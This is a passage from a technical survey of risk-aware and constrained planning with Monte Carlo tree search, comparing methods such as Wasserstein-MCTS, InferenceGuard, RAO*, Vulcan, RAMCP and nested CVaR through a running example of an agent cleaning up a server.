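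The calculation can be done step by step because the sets are unrelated, a property called rectangularity. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that later work relaxed this condition to require only that the sets be independent from one state to another. Under both versions, the model can be wrong in the worst direction at every step. At r = 0.1, both of Script's probabilities double and its mean harm rises from 1 to 4. If the designer thinks only one of them could be wrong, the right figure is 2. A doubling at each of ten such steps would multiply mean harm by 1,024. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, confirm that treating linked errors as independent can only make the estimate more pessimistic.

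The table also leaves out harms that a plan doesn't list. Strictly, total variation allows probability to move to any state, so the backup needs the worst value across all states, which a planner usually can't compute. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by assuming a known failure state with the worst possible value. If destroyed data is that state and r is 0.05, the scores become 8.8 for Compress, 8 for Prune and 6.5 for Script. Each score now includes 0.05 × 100 = 5 points for a disaster that could follow any action. This protects against unlisted harms, but as r grows, those points outweigh the differences between plans and the tie returns.

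### Robust backups inside tree search

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) built a robust backup into MCTS in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. Their planner, Robust-Power-UCT, estimates transition probabilities from how often each next state follows an action, then computes the worst mean value under any distribution within a chosen distance of those estimates. They tried several distances, including total variation and Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how much probability moves and how far.

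One test was Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent slips at random and must avoid hazards. The planners assumed a slip probability of 0.3. When the true probability was 0.5, the ordinary planner reached the goal in 7% of runs, the total variation version in 8% and the Wasserstein version in 20%. When the assumption was correct, the rates were 10%, 12% and 32%. The Wasserstein version did about three times as well as the ordinary planner even when the model was correct, so protection against model error can't fully explain its advantage. The paper suggests that robust planning favours more reliable strategies in general. But the total variation version barely helped, which makes the choice of distance seem more important than robustness itself.

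A planner that uses averages can still miss outcomes when sampling, but it can bound the resulting error. Massas and Indelman do this in CAR-MCTS, which uses the model's probabilities for the sampled outcomes and assumes first the best and then the worst about the rest. Suppose the search has sampled Script staying in the temporary directories and Script reaching the shared folder without destroying data, and these outcomes have a total probability of 0.99. If the model's probabilities are correct, the remaining 0.01 can add at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the mean, so Script's mean harm is between 0 and 1. This proves that it is lower than Compress's 4, even though no simulation has destroyed anything. The method doesn't help a planner that uses the worst outcome, because any unsampled probability, however small, means a harm of 100 is still possible.

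CAR-MCTS needs the model's actual probabilities, so a simulator that only produces samples is not enough. Its advantage is that it works only with the outcomes it has sampled. Its decision time stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds as Massas and Indelman increased the number of states from a hundred to over a million, while Robust-Power-UCT's rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds. On a larger Frozen Lake, CAR-MCTS kept nearly its full return when its model had a slip probability of 0.5 and the true value was 0.05. That model was too pessimistic, but an overly optimistic one is more worrying for safety.

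### Wasserstein-MCTS: a margin that shrinks with visits

The safety margin that Zhang and colleagues add to estimated harm is based on Wasserstein distance. Their planner, Wasserstein-MCTS, puts a limit on the sum below, while CVaR-MCTS, from the same paper, limits the tail average alone:

estimated tail average + ε₀ / (alpha · √N(s)),

where N(s) counts visits to the node and the designer sets ε₀. The division by alpha is there because an error can fall entirely within the tail. If outcomes shift by 0.01 on average, the mean rises by at most 0.01, but the average of the worst tenth can rise by 0.1.

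The paper proves that if the estimate plus margin is within the limit, the true tail average is too, except with probability at most 2/T² + 2·exp(−2ε₀²), where T is the number of simulations. This guarantee is meaningful only if ε₀ is above about 0.59, and 95% confidence requires about 1.36. With alpha at 0.1 and harm on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin after 100 visits to the node would be 1.36, which is more than the greatest possible harm. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 18,000 visits.

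Another problem is that the formula for selecting actions bases the margin on visits to the node, so every action there gets the same margin, which cancels out when the planner compares them. The margin could still have an effect by changing the penalty weight λ. One of the paper's proofs uses visits to the individual action instead, which would make the planner more cautious about actions it has rarely tried, as one expects of a safety margin.

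The main experiments covered four simulated driving tasks, with 30 runs of each. Harm ranged from 0 to 1 per step, and a crash counted as 1. On the highway task, Wasserstein-MCTS had a worst-10% average harm of 0.236, compared with 0.298 for CVaR-MCTS and 0.695 for ordinary MCTS. It also earned the most reward, 0.836 against 0.763 and 0.414. The ranking was the same on the other three tasks.

These differences are large but hard to relate to the safety limit, which was 4 over 20 steps, or 0.2 per step. If the reported harms are averages per step, Wasserstein-MCTS exceeded the limit on all four tasks, with tail averages from 0.236 to 0.270. If they are totals, even ordinary MCTS was far below the limit. The experiments also didn't deliberately make the planner's model differ from the simulator, so they don't show how much the margin helps when the model is wrong.

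### InferenceGuard: a hard limit on generated text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies a limit on total harm to the text a language model writes. In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability one". In the paper's method, InferenceGuard, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or piece of a word. A separate cost model scores harm as the response grows.

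The state also includes the remaining budget z, which starts at 10 and changes with every token:

new z = (z − harm of this token) / γ.

Dividing by the discount factor keeps the budget in the same units as the next token's harm. Harm is never negative, so once a response has used up its budget, later tokens cannot restore it. The method then sets the response's task cost to infinity.

An infinite penalty for exceeding the budget turns an ordinary average into a worst-case test. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget has an infinite average cost. So if some policy has a finite average cost, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. In the clean-up, with a budget of 20, the penalty rules out Prune and Script and leaves Compress, just as the worst-case backup did.

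Real programs use a large finite penalty, and its size can change which option wins. Suppose the penalty for exceeding the budget is 100 points of reward. Script exceeds the budget with probability 0.01, so it scores 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9 and beats Compress, which scores 5. Compress wins only if the penalty is above 500, and that threshold rises as the probability of exceeding the budget falls.

InferenceGuard searches by sampling 128 continuations of 32 tokens each and extending the best quarter. A small critic network predicts from the language model's internal state whether the finished response will stay within the budget. If every continuation looks unsafe, the search tries again and avoids the tokens that failed at each position.

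Ji and colleagues tested this on a dataset with 3,400 test prompts, using one model without safety training, Alpaca-7B, and one with it, Beaver-7B-v3.

| | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget, model alone | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| Within budget, InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| Within budget, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 100% |
| Seconds per response, model alone | 1.1 | 1.2 |
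| Seconds per response, InferenceGuard with critic | 71 | 39 |

Tracking the budget worked better than applying a fixed penalty for harm. On Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard kept 91% of responses within budget, while a similar search with a fixed penalty and twice as many samples kept only 52%. The theorem doesn't rule out the remaining 9% because it describes the best possible policy, and a search over 128 samples may miss a safe continuation even if one exists.

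The perfect score for Beaver-7B-v3 may also overstate its safety. The cost model both guided the search and graded the results, so any harmful response it misclassified counted as safe. Even with a perfect grader, zero failures in 3,400 responses would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 1,100.

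## Backing up the probability of failure under a limit

A planner can also back up execution risk, the probability that a run fails at some point, and keep it under a limit. Moss and colleagues note that industries such as aviation and finance often state their safety requirements this way.

If an action fails immediately with probability p, and otherwise leads to a later failure with probability p′, its execution risk is

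p + (1 − p) · p′.

The factor 1 − p is there because a run can only fail later if it has survived so far. An action usually has several safe outcomes, each with its own later risk. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, therefore write the calculation as

R(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′),

where r(s, a) is the immediate probability of failure and the sum covers only the safe next states.

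In the clean-up, suppose failure means a harm of 50 or more, so that only destroyed data counts. Letting the script continue at the shared folder has a 10% risk of failure. Script's first step can't cause a failure by itself, so Script's execution risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10% = 1%. Compress and Prune have no risk of failure. Under a 2% limit, all three plans are acceptable and the agent picks Script because it has the highest reward. A 0.5% limit rules out Script, so the agent picks Prune.

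The agent chooses Prune even though its mean harm is three times Script's, because a harm of 30 doesn't count as a failure. If the designer lowered the failure threshold to 20, Prune's failure probability would be 10%, and only Compress would meet the 0.5% limit.

As Ayton and Williams point out, execution risk is a form of mean harm if failure ends the run, so Lagrangian methods and Threshold UCT work here too. But some designers want a single definite plan, or a bound on risk that holds even if the search stops early. Several planners try to provide these.

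### Why risk on one branch affects another

Suppose the agent is about to learn which of two servers it will clean, A or B, each with probability 0.5. On either server it can choose Prune, which earns 9 with no risk, or Script, which has a 1% risk and earns 10 on A and 14 on B. The overall limit on risk is 0.5%.

Using Script on one server adds 0.5 × 1% = 0.5% to the overall risk, so the agent can use it on one server but not on both. It should use Script on B and Prune on A, for an average reward of 11.5. If Script earned only 9.5 on B, the agent should use Script on A instead. The right action on A therefore depends on the rewards available on B, even though an agent on A will never see B. An ordinary backup selects the action at each node using only what follows that node, so it can't take B's rewards into account when selecting the action on A.

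As with a limit on mean harm, the best policy may be random. In the original clean-up with a 0.5% limit, a coin toss between Prune and Script has a risk of exactly 0.5% and an average reward of 9.5, which beats the 9 from Prune alone. Ayton and Williams prefer deterministic policies anyway, because they are easier to interpret and repeat, and because random ones are hard to execute reliably when several agents are involved. This preference makes the calculation harder, because finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete, while an algorithm can find the best random one in polynomial time.

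A fixed penalty for failure doesn't solve this either. Suppose a cautious version of Script has a reward of 9.4 and a risk of 0.5%, which makes it the best single plan under the 0.5% limit. If failure costs M points, this plan scores 9.4 − 0.005M, Prune scores 9 and Script scores 10 − 0.01M. The cautious version beats Prune only if M is below 80, and it beats Script only if M is above 120, so no value of M makes it the best choice. Ayton and Williams give a similar example.

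### RAO*: ruling out branches with optimistic guesses

In *RAO* (2016), Santana, Thiébaux and Williams present RAO*, a planner that searches for the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. It builds the tree outwards from the current situation. For situations it hasn't explored yet, it uses an estimate that never understates the reward still available and another that never overstates the remaining risk. If an action breaks the limit even on the low estimate of its risk, further search can't make it acceptable, so the planner drops that branch. Santana and colleagues tested RAO* on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a later application to self-driving cars, in a restricted setting where the planner knew how likely the other vehicles were to take each action.

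A planner can safely use the low guess to rule actions out, but not to approve them. A simple low guess counts only the immediate risk of the next action, which is zero for Script. Under a 0.5% limit, the planner keeps Script as an option until the search explores the shared folder, finds a 10% risk there and raises Script's total to 1%. If time runs out before that, the planner returns Script and reports no risk.

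Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, construct a more extreme case. The limit is two-thirds, and RAO* stops early with a policy whose estimated risk is one-quarter. The true risk is three-quarters, because the search treated an unexplored state as safe. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, note that an action must pass the pruning test to meet the limit but may pass and still exceed it, so the planner has to check every action that passes.

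RAO* also applies the limit more strictly than the definition of a chance constraint requires. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, it enforces the limit from every belief in the tree at which the agent still has to act, as well as from the start. A 2% limit therefore rules out Script because of the 10% risk at the shared folder, just as C-MCTS's limit on mean harm blocked the script there. The stricter version suits a designer who never wants the agent to knowingly take a 10% risk, however unlikely it was to reach that position. It reduces reward whenever a plan is safe overall but has one dangerous branch.

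Zhitnikov and Indelman propose making this choice explicit with two settings: how safe each belief along the way must be, and how likely the agent must be to meet that standard throughout.

### Vulcan: checking one run at a time

Ayton and Williams avoid the coupling between branches with a test that applies to each run separately. For a run that ends safely, let S be the product of 1 − r over all its actions, where r is each action's immediate probability of failure. The run's sequence execution risk is

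(1 − S) / S,

and for a run that fails it is zero by definition. They prove that the average of this quantity over all runs equals the policy's execution risk. The table checks this for Script.

| Run | Probability | S | Sequence execution risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script stays in temporary directories | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Script reaches the shared folder, data survive | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.111 |
| Script reaches the shared folder and destroys data | 0.01 | – | 0 |

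The average is 0.09 × 0.111 = 0.01, which is Script's execution risk. If no run exceeds the limit, the average can't exceed it either. The planner Vulcan can therefore delete any action that leads to a run over the limit and otherwise use ordinary MCTS.

The test is sufficient but not necessary, so it can rule out an action whose true risk is within the limit. This happens to Script under the 2% limit. The run with 0.111 fails the test, so Vulcan deletes the option of letting the script continue. That leaves no action at the shared folder, so Vulcan deletes Script as well. It then picks Prune and gives up a tenth of the reward, although Script's true risk is only half the limit.

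In the paper's experiments, the loss was smaller. A player chose among three gambling machines, each with a known 0.05% to 0.15% chance of breaking per play, and any breakdown ended the game. Over two to eight plays, the policy that Vulcan converges to earned between 0% and 3.3% less than the best deterministic policy. This is probably a favourable case for Vulcan because the machines carried similar risks and no single run was much more dangerous than the rest, whereas Script concentrates all its risk in one branch.

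The test makes planning much faster. Even a version of Vulcan that searched the whole tree was 600 times as fast at six plays as an exact method for deterministic policies, and over 50 times as fast as one that allowed random policies. RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan in games of up to seven plays, but with ten plays it took 3,516 seconds to find the best policy. Vulcan needed 310 seconds to reliably produce complete policies, which earned 1.2% less on average than the best one. In a larger problem with about 35 trillion possible histories, Vulcan planned a route for an exploration vehicle in three minutes.

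Stopping the search early can leave failures undetected here too. Before returning a policy, Vulcan checks the immediate outcomes it hasn't sampled, but it can't check what follows them. In the ten-play game, short searches sometimes reported more reward than longer ones because they hadn't yet found the runs that broke the limit.

Vulcan also lets the limit depend on reward, since people often accept more risk for a better result. For example, a designer could allow a 0.1% risk for each point of expected reward, so a plan with an expected reward of 10 points could have a risk of up to 1%. Ayton and Williams require that the allowed risk never fall as reward increases, and that each further point raise it by no more than the previous point did.

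### Linear programs over the sampled tree

Chatterjee and colleagues do the opposite of RAO* and assume that everything unexplored will fail. Their planner, risk-aware POMCP (RAMCP), starts with an upper bound of 100% on the risk and lowers it each time a simulation succeeds. Sampling Script's two harmless outcomes is enough to bring the bound down to the true risk of 1%, as it was for CAR-MCTS's upper bound on mean harm. If the world model is right, the bound is never below the true risk, though it can be far above it.

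RAMCP then solves a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear limits. In the clean-up, the unknowns are the probabilities of choosing each plan, written x with the plan's initial:

maximise 5x_C + 9x_P + 10x_S

subject to x_C + x_P + x_S = 1 and 0.01x_S ≤ 0.005.

The solution is again to choose Prune and Script with probability one-half each. For a deeper tree, the program has an unknown for every node and action, and its constraints make the probability leaving each node equal the probability arriving there. All the branches share one limit, so the program solves for them together.

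The solution also gives a risk for each possible observation after the first action, and this becomes the limit for the next decision. If no policy in the explored tree meets the limit, RAMCP picks the action with the lowest upper bound and can report that it couldn't guarantee the limit. Chatterjee and colleagues also measured the benefit of randomising in experiments where a robot did tasks in a maze. With a permitted risk of 41%, randomised policies earned 1,167 on average, against 645 for deterministic ones. In a smaller maze with a permitted risk of 30%, the figures were 696 and 107.

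Exact bounds are slow to compute. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) keeps the linear program but adds a learned predictor that estimates the reward and risk beyond the edge of the tree. The resulting planner, RAlph, has no formal guarantee. Brázdil and colleagues compared it with a version of RAMCP modified to handle failure states.

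| Task | Limit | Failures, RAMCP | Failures, RAlph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 20 states | 10% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Maze, 1,136 states | 10% | 64.9% | 0.1% |
| Maze, 6.5 million states | 10% | Timed out | 6.2% |
| Random walk, 50 states | 5% | 23.4% | 3.5% |

In the 1,136-state maze, giving RAMCP five times as many simulations only reduced its failure rate to 41.1%. This is consistent with its guarantee that the failure probability won't exceed the larger of the limit and the upper bound found in the first search. If the first search finds few successful runs, that bound is high and the guarantee is weak. In practice, RAlph's good predictor was safer than RAMCP's valid but loose bound, at least on tasks where RAlph could practise first.

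### ConstrainedZero: a learned risk estimate and a moving threshold

Moss and colleagues train ConstrainedZero's neural network to predict risk using complete runs, labeling each step 1 if the run fails at that step or later, and 0 otherwise. During search, the planner uses the network's output as p′, combines it with the immediate risk p, and keeps a running mean of the result for each action. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using a GNN* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2024) similarly replaces a route planner's simulated runs with a graph neural network that predicts each move's value and failure probability.

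The obvious next step would be to allow only actions whose estimated risk is below the target. But if the estimates are too high, no action may qualify. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each node its own threshold, which starts at the target and changes after every visit:

threshold ← threshold + η · (e − target).

Here η is a step size, and e is 1 if the action just explored has an estimated risk above the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The planner also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risk estimates at the node, so that at least one action always qualifies.

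This rule can raise the threshold well above the target. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.1, one visit to an action with an estimated risk of 5% raises the threshold to 10.9%. If 5% is the highest estimate at the node, the planner lowers the threshold to 5%, and the action now qualifies. Each later visit to an action within the threshold lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, so getting back to 1% takes 40 such visits. The threshold can also fall below the target, but the planner chooses actions using the higher of the two, so the adjustment can only loosen the limit.

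It is therefore surprising that the adjustment made the agent much safer. Moss and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed threshold and ran each version 100 times per task.

| Task | Target | Failures, moving threshold | Failures, fixed threshold | Return, moving | Return, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 13.07 | 27.47 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | −0.74 | −1.00 |
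| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 2.62 | 6.18 |

In LightDark, an agent moves along a line and must stop at the origin. It can see its position clearly only near a light some distance away, so the safe plan is to visit the light first. The version with a fixed threshold earned about twice as much reward but stopped in the wrong place in two-thirds of its runs.

The paper's explanation is that a fixed constraint doesn't account for the outcomes of the agent's actions. The selection formula suggests a more specific reason. It multiplies an action's score by zero if the action's estimated risk is over the threshold, so when every action is over, all the scores are zero and the risk estimates stop affecting the choice. A moving threshold prevents this because the action with the lowest risk estimate always stays within it. If this is the reason, a fixed limit might do just as well if the agent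 chose the least risky action whenever every action was over the limit, as RAMCP does, but the paper doesn't test this.

The moving threshold depends on a good predictor. Without the networks, the search failed in 32% of the collision avoidance runs and in every carbon storage run. The 1% result on LightDark doesn't show that the method enforces a 1% limit, because the threshold can exceed the target and 100 runs are too few to confirm a rate that low. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold may cause deviations from the target.

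### Backing up the safest action and taking another

*Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Carpin and Thayer, 2022) plans routes for a robot that collects rewards at different places. Travel times are random, and the robot fails if it runs out of time before reaching its destination. For each move, the planner estimates the value and the probability of failure. Moss and colleagues report that this planner backs up failure probabilities from the best case, whereas ConstrainedZero averages them.

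Backing up the lowest risk among the available actions is correct if the agent will take the safest one. Suppose a move leads to a state with two options, one with a reward of 5 and no risk and the other with a reward of 10 and a 10% risk. This backup assigns the move zero risk. If the reward backup takes the higher reward, the move appears to offer a reward of 10 at no risk, which no policy can achieve. The move passes a 2% risk limit, but an agent that then goes for the higher reward runs a 10% risk.

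If the planner enforces the limit again at the second place, the agent will take the safe option and the reported risk was right. But the planner overstated the reward, and the agent may have passed up a better first move because of it. The planner should calculate both risk and reward from the action the agent will take.

Like other running means in MCTS, ConstrainedZero's usually err the other way and overstate risk, because they include exploratory moves.

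Brázdil and colleagues use a best-case estimate for a different purpose, to work out how much risk remains after each step. In one of their examples the limit is 60%, and the agent's first action fails half the time. If it survives, the remaining limit must be 20%, because 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%. In general,

new limit = (old limit − risk assigned to the other outcomes) / probability of this outcome,

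where each of the other outcomes counts in proportion to its probability. RAlph assigns to each outcome the lowest risk achievable after it.

This calculation can allow the same risk twice. Suppose the limit is 2%, an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the agent could avoid all risk at either. Whichever state the agent reaches, the calculation assumes no risk at the other and allows 2% / 0.5 = 4%. The overall risk can therefore be 4%, twice the limit. RAlph nevertheless stayed within the limit in all the reported tests, so the effect may be small when the risk predictions are somewhat high.

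### Failures with a shared cause

Moss and colleagues derive the formula p + (1 − p) · p′ by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. The formula doesn't need this assumption if p′ is the probability of failing later given that the agent has survived this step. It can be wrong if the planner uses a p′ that isn't conditioned on survival.

Suppose a clean-up job has five steps, and each one destroys data if a certain setting is wrong. The agent can't see the setting but believes it is wrong with probability 10%. Each step considered separately has a 10% risk, and treating the steps as independent gives

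1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

The true risk is 10%. A wrong setting makes the first step fail, so if the first step succeeds, the setting must be right and the other four steps are safe. A planner that updates its belief after each successful step gets p′ = 0 for the remaining steps and the correct total, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 10%.

Assuming that steps fail independently can also make the estimated risk too low. Suppose an agent has to empty five folders, one of which is shared, and it doesn't know which. Each folder has a 20% chance of being the shared one, so assuming independence gives a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of emptying the shared folder. The true chance is 100%, because the agent empties all five. Each folder that turns out not to be shared makes the remaining ones more likely to be, so the probability of failure, given that no earlier folder was shared, rises from 20% at the first folder to 100% at the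 fifth.

Backing up the probability of failure correctly requires two versions of the agent's belief. As Zhitnikov and Indelman explain, a chance constraint carries forward only the part of the belief in which the agent is still safe, while the reward calculation carries forward all of it. The predicted observations can therefore differ between the two calculations, which makes the planner more complicated. This difficulty does not arise in a fully observed problem, because the state already contains everything that affects later failures.

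### Discounting future risk

Planners often discount later rewards, and it is easy to apply the same discount to risk. ConstrainedZero has a setting for this, δ, which changes the recursion to

p + δ · (1 − p) · p′.

The result is the execution risk when δ equals 1. With a lower δ, it is not the probability of any event in the original problem, but the planner still compares it with a limit stated as a probability.

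An agent that runs a 1% risk of failure at each of 50 steps has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% probability of failing at some point. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the recursion gives about 9%, so the plan would satisfy a 10% limit. Over 500 steps, the true probability rises to 99.3%, while the discounted figure is still about 9%.

Discounting suits rewards that are worth less when they come later, but it would undercount late failures, such as a run that destroys data at step 50. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) rules out discounting for this reason. The paper gives failure an infinite cost and proves that, without a discount, the policy with the lowest cost also has the lowest probability of failure. This removes the need for a limit but allows no trade-off between risk and reward, since the planner would give up any amount of reward for a slightly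 lower risk.

Discounting later failures lowers the estimated risk of a plan even when those failures are only harder to predict. A designer who still wants some discount because predictions far into the future are unreliable could instead shorten the horizon and state the limit for that horizon. This at least makes clear which risks the planner has left out.

### Renewing the limit at every step

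Most agents that use MCTS plan again after each action, so their total risk can exceed a limit that every individual plan meets. Suppose the limit is 1%, and at each of 50 steps the agent can take either a safe action or a more rewarding one with a 1% risk of failure. The first plan takes the risky action now and the safe one at the other 49 steps, for a total risk of 1%. If the agent survives, it plans again with a fresh 1% limit, and the new plan also takes the risky action first. The agent therefore takes the risky action at every step, and its total risk is 39.5%, the same as if there had been no limit.

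Enforcing the limit at every node within a single plan, as RAO* does, makes the planner more cautious because the limit at the start still applies. Replanning with a fresh limit removes the original one. Carpin and Thayer's planner partly does this. After each move, it updates the time remaining but solves the problem again with the same permitted probability of failure.

To avoid this, the agent has to subtract the risk it has already taken. If it has just survived an action with risk r, the remaining limit is

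(old limit − r) / (1 − r).

A 1% limit falls to 0.6% after an action with a 0.4% risk, and to zero after an action with a 1% risk. RAMCP and RAlph both carry a limit forward this way, with the adjustment for different outcomes described above.

An agent that uses its whole risk allowance early may later find that every action carries some risk, so it has to stop or exceed the limit. A 1% limit spread evenly over 50 steps allows a risk of only about 0.02% per step, which is smaller than the error in most estimates of failure probability.

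## Backing up the tail average at every step

Averages can hide rare disasters, and the worst-outcome backup ignores how unlikely an outcome is. Nested CVaR is a compromise. At each chance node, the planner averages the worst alpha share of the possible next values and passes that single number up the tree. For harm costs, the recursion is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · CVaR[V(s′)]

V(s) = min over a of Q(s, a),

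with the same alpha at every node.

In the clean-up at alpha 0.1, Compress always causes a harm of 4, so it scores 4. Prune causes a harm of 30 with probability 0.1, so the worst tenth of its outcomes are all 30s and it scores 30. For Script, the calculation starts at the shared folder, where the worst tenth of outcomes is destroyed data, a harm of 100. One step back, the script reaches that folder with probability 0.1, so the worst tenth of its outcomes are all scored 100 and Script scores 100. A limit of 40 therefore rules out Script, and the agent picks Prune over Compress for its higher reward.

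| Alpha | Compress | Prune | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 30 | 100 |

Over this range, Prune's score is 3/alpha and Script's is 1/alpha². The planner divides by alpha at each chance node, and Script has two of them.

### Caution grows with depth

With alpha at 0.1, averaging over the worst 10% at each of two steps makes Script's score reflect only the 1% of runs in which a harm of 100 occurs. A designer might expect the score to describe the worst 10% of runs, where the average harm is 10.

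CVaR can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 1/alpha, and nested CVaR does this again at every chance node. After six nodes at alpha 0.1, a chain of six bad events, each with a 10% probability, is weighted as if it were certain, although its probability is one in a million. In a deep tree, the method can therefore behave much like the worst-outcome backup. Robust planning had the same problem when it let the model be wrong in the worst direction at every step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) credits Bäuerle and Glauner with establishing a formal connection between nested CVaR and robust planning in 2022.

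In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) describe an agent that can accept a sure loss of 4 or take an action that gains 2 nine times in ten. In the tenth case, three more 10% events in a row would lead to a loss of 5. That loss has a probability of one in 10,000, but at an alpha of 0.1 the agent accepts the sure loss of 4 to avoid it.

The score also depends on how the world model divides a run into steps. A coarser model could treat Script as a single chance node that destroys data with probability 0.01. Script would then score 10, below the limit of 40, so the agent would run it even though the server hasn't changed. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with identical distributions of total reward. CVaR of the total is 0.41 for both, but nested CVaR is 0.33 for one and 0.36 for the other. This is probably part of why *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement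 Learning and Planning* (2023) calls such step-by-step measures harder to interpret.

Nested CVaR can be less strict than CVaR computed over whole runs. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 1% risk of a disaster with harm 100 that ends the run. At alpha 0.1, the recursion raises each 1% risk to 10%, so nested CVaR is 100 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 88. The true probability of disaster over the run is 18%, so the worst tenth of runs all end in disaster and the whole-run CVaR is 100.

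A designer can counter the growth by using a milder alpha at each step. To limit the total multiplication to a factor of 10 over d steps, alpha would be 0.1^(1/d), which is 0.316 for two steps and 0.955 for fifty. But no single setting suits both plans. With 0.316, Script scores 10, the same as its average over the worst 10% of runs. Prune's risk comes in a single step, so its score falls to 9.5, even though the worst 10% of its runs average 30.

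Once the worst outcome's probability reaches alpha, raising it further doesn't change the score. If the script reached the shared folder nine times in ten instead of one, it would still score 100. Nested CVaR, like the worst-outcome backup, can therefore give a bad plan and a much worse one the same score.

### Plans the agent will follow

The main advantage of nested CVaR is that it gives the agent no reason to abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent can stop the script at the shared folder, which leaves some files half-moved and causes a harm of 20. A planner that scores plans by the worst tenth of whole runs prefers, at the start, to let the script continue, because continuing scores 10 and stopping scores 20. If it applies the same measure again at the folder, continuing scores 100, so it stops and abandons the plan that led it to choose Script.

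The nested planner compares 100 with 20 at the folder from the start, so it plans to stop there and backs up 20. Script is now within the limit of 40, and the agent can choose it knowing what it will do if things go wrong. Economists call this time consistency. This holds as long as the world model and the estimates don't change when the agent plans again.

Gagne and Dayan show a possible drawback of this consistency with an agent that starts in the top left corner of a grid, above a lava pit. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the lava. Any move may push the agent downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At alpha 0.18, an agent that reapplied whole-run CVaR in every state headed for the right exit but turned back if it slipped down. The nested agent stuck to its plan, but that plan was to take the left exit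 immediately. At higher and lower values of alpha, the approaches agreed more closely.

The recursion is also easy to compute. Reducing the harm at a later node can never increase the score of an earlier one, so the planner can choose the best action at each node separately and work backwards, as it does with averages. It doesn't need to include the harm so far in the state, divide a risk budget among branches or choose actions at random. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, Hardy and Wirch introduced the measure in 2004, and later authors proved that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

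These results apply when the planner only minimises nested CVaR. Adding a reward and a risk limit can bring the inconsistency back. At alpha 0.2, without the option to stop, Script scores 25 at the root, within the limit of 40, but 50 at the shared folder. An agent that reapplies the same limit there has no permitted action, as happened with C-MCTS.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend nested CVaR for tasks where some states are unacceptable at any stage. Their example is an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls might fail at any moment. They think CVaR of the total suits finance better, where a bad result is a larger cost but not fatal. This division is reasonable for short horizons, but on a long flight the pessimism compounded at each step could make staying on the ground the only acceptable plan.

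### Nested CVaR when the state is uncertain

In a January 2026 paper, Pariente and Indelman build nested CVaR into three planners for partially observed problems. Each planner represents a belief as a list of weighted possible states, called particles.

Sparse sampling is the simplest of the three. It tries every action from a belief, draws a fixed number of next beliefs for each, and repeats this down to the horizon. Then, working back up the tree, it computes the CVaR of the sampled values for each action and keeps the action with the lowest CVaR. The tree grows so quickly that the method suits only short horizons.

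PFT-DPW and POMCPOW are versions of MCTS that handle continuous actions and observations. They limit branching by progressive widening, which allows a node about k · N^b children after N visits. If k is 2 and b is 0.5, a node can have about 20 children after 100 visits. While a node is at its limit, the search revisits existing children instead of adding more. Each simulation in PFT-DPW moves a whole belief forward, whereas POMCPOW simulates one possible state at a time and builds the belief at each later node from the states that reach it.

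After each simulation, Pariente and Indelman's versions return along the path and recompute the score of each action they took:

Q = mean immediate cost + CVaR of the current values of all its children.

The action node then takes the lowest Q among its actions. Harm from exploratory moves inflates a running mean but not this minimum, although the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

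Each simulation continues to a maximum depth, and any harm beyond that depth counts as zero. The planners don't use playouts because updating a tail average, unlike a mean, requires all the other results as well as the new one. Pariente and Indelman also change the exploration bonus, deriving it from their error bound for nested CVaR. The new bonus includes a factor of 1/√alpha, which is about 3.2 when alpha is 0.1, so the search tries neglected actions more often. This is sensible because only a small share of the samples affects each score.

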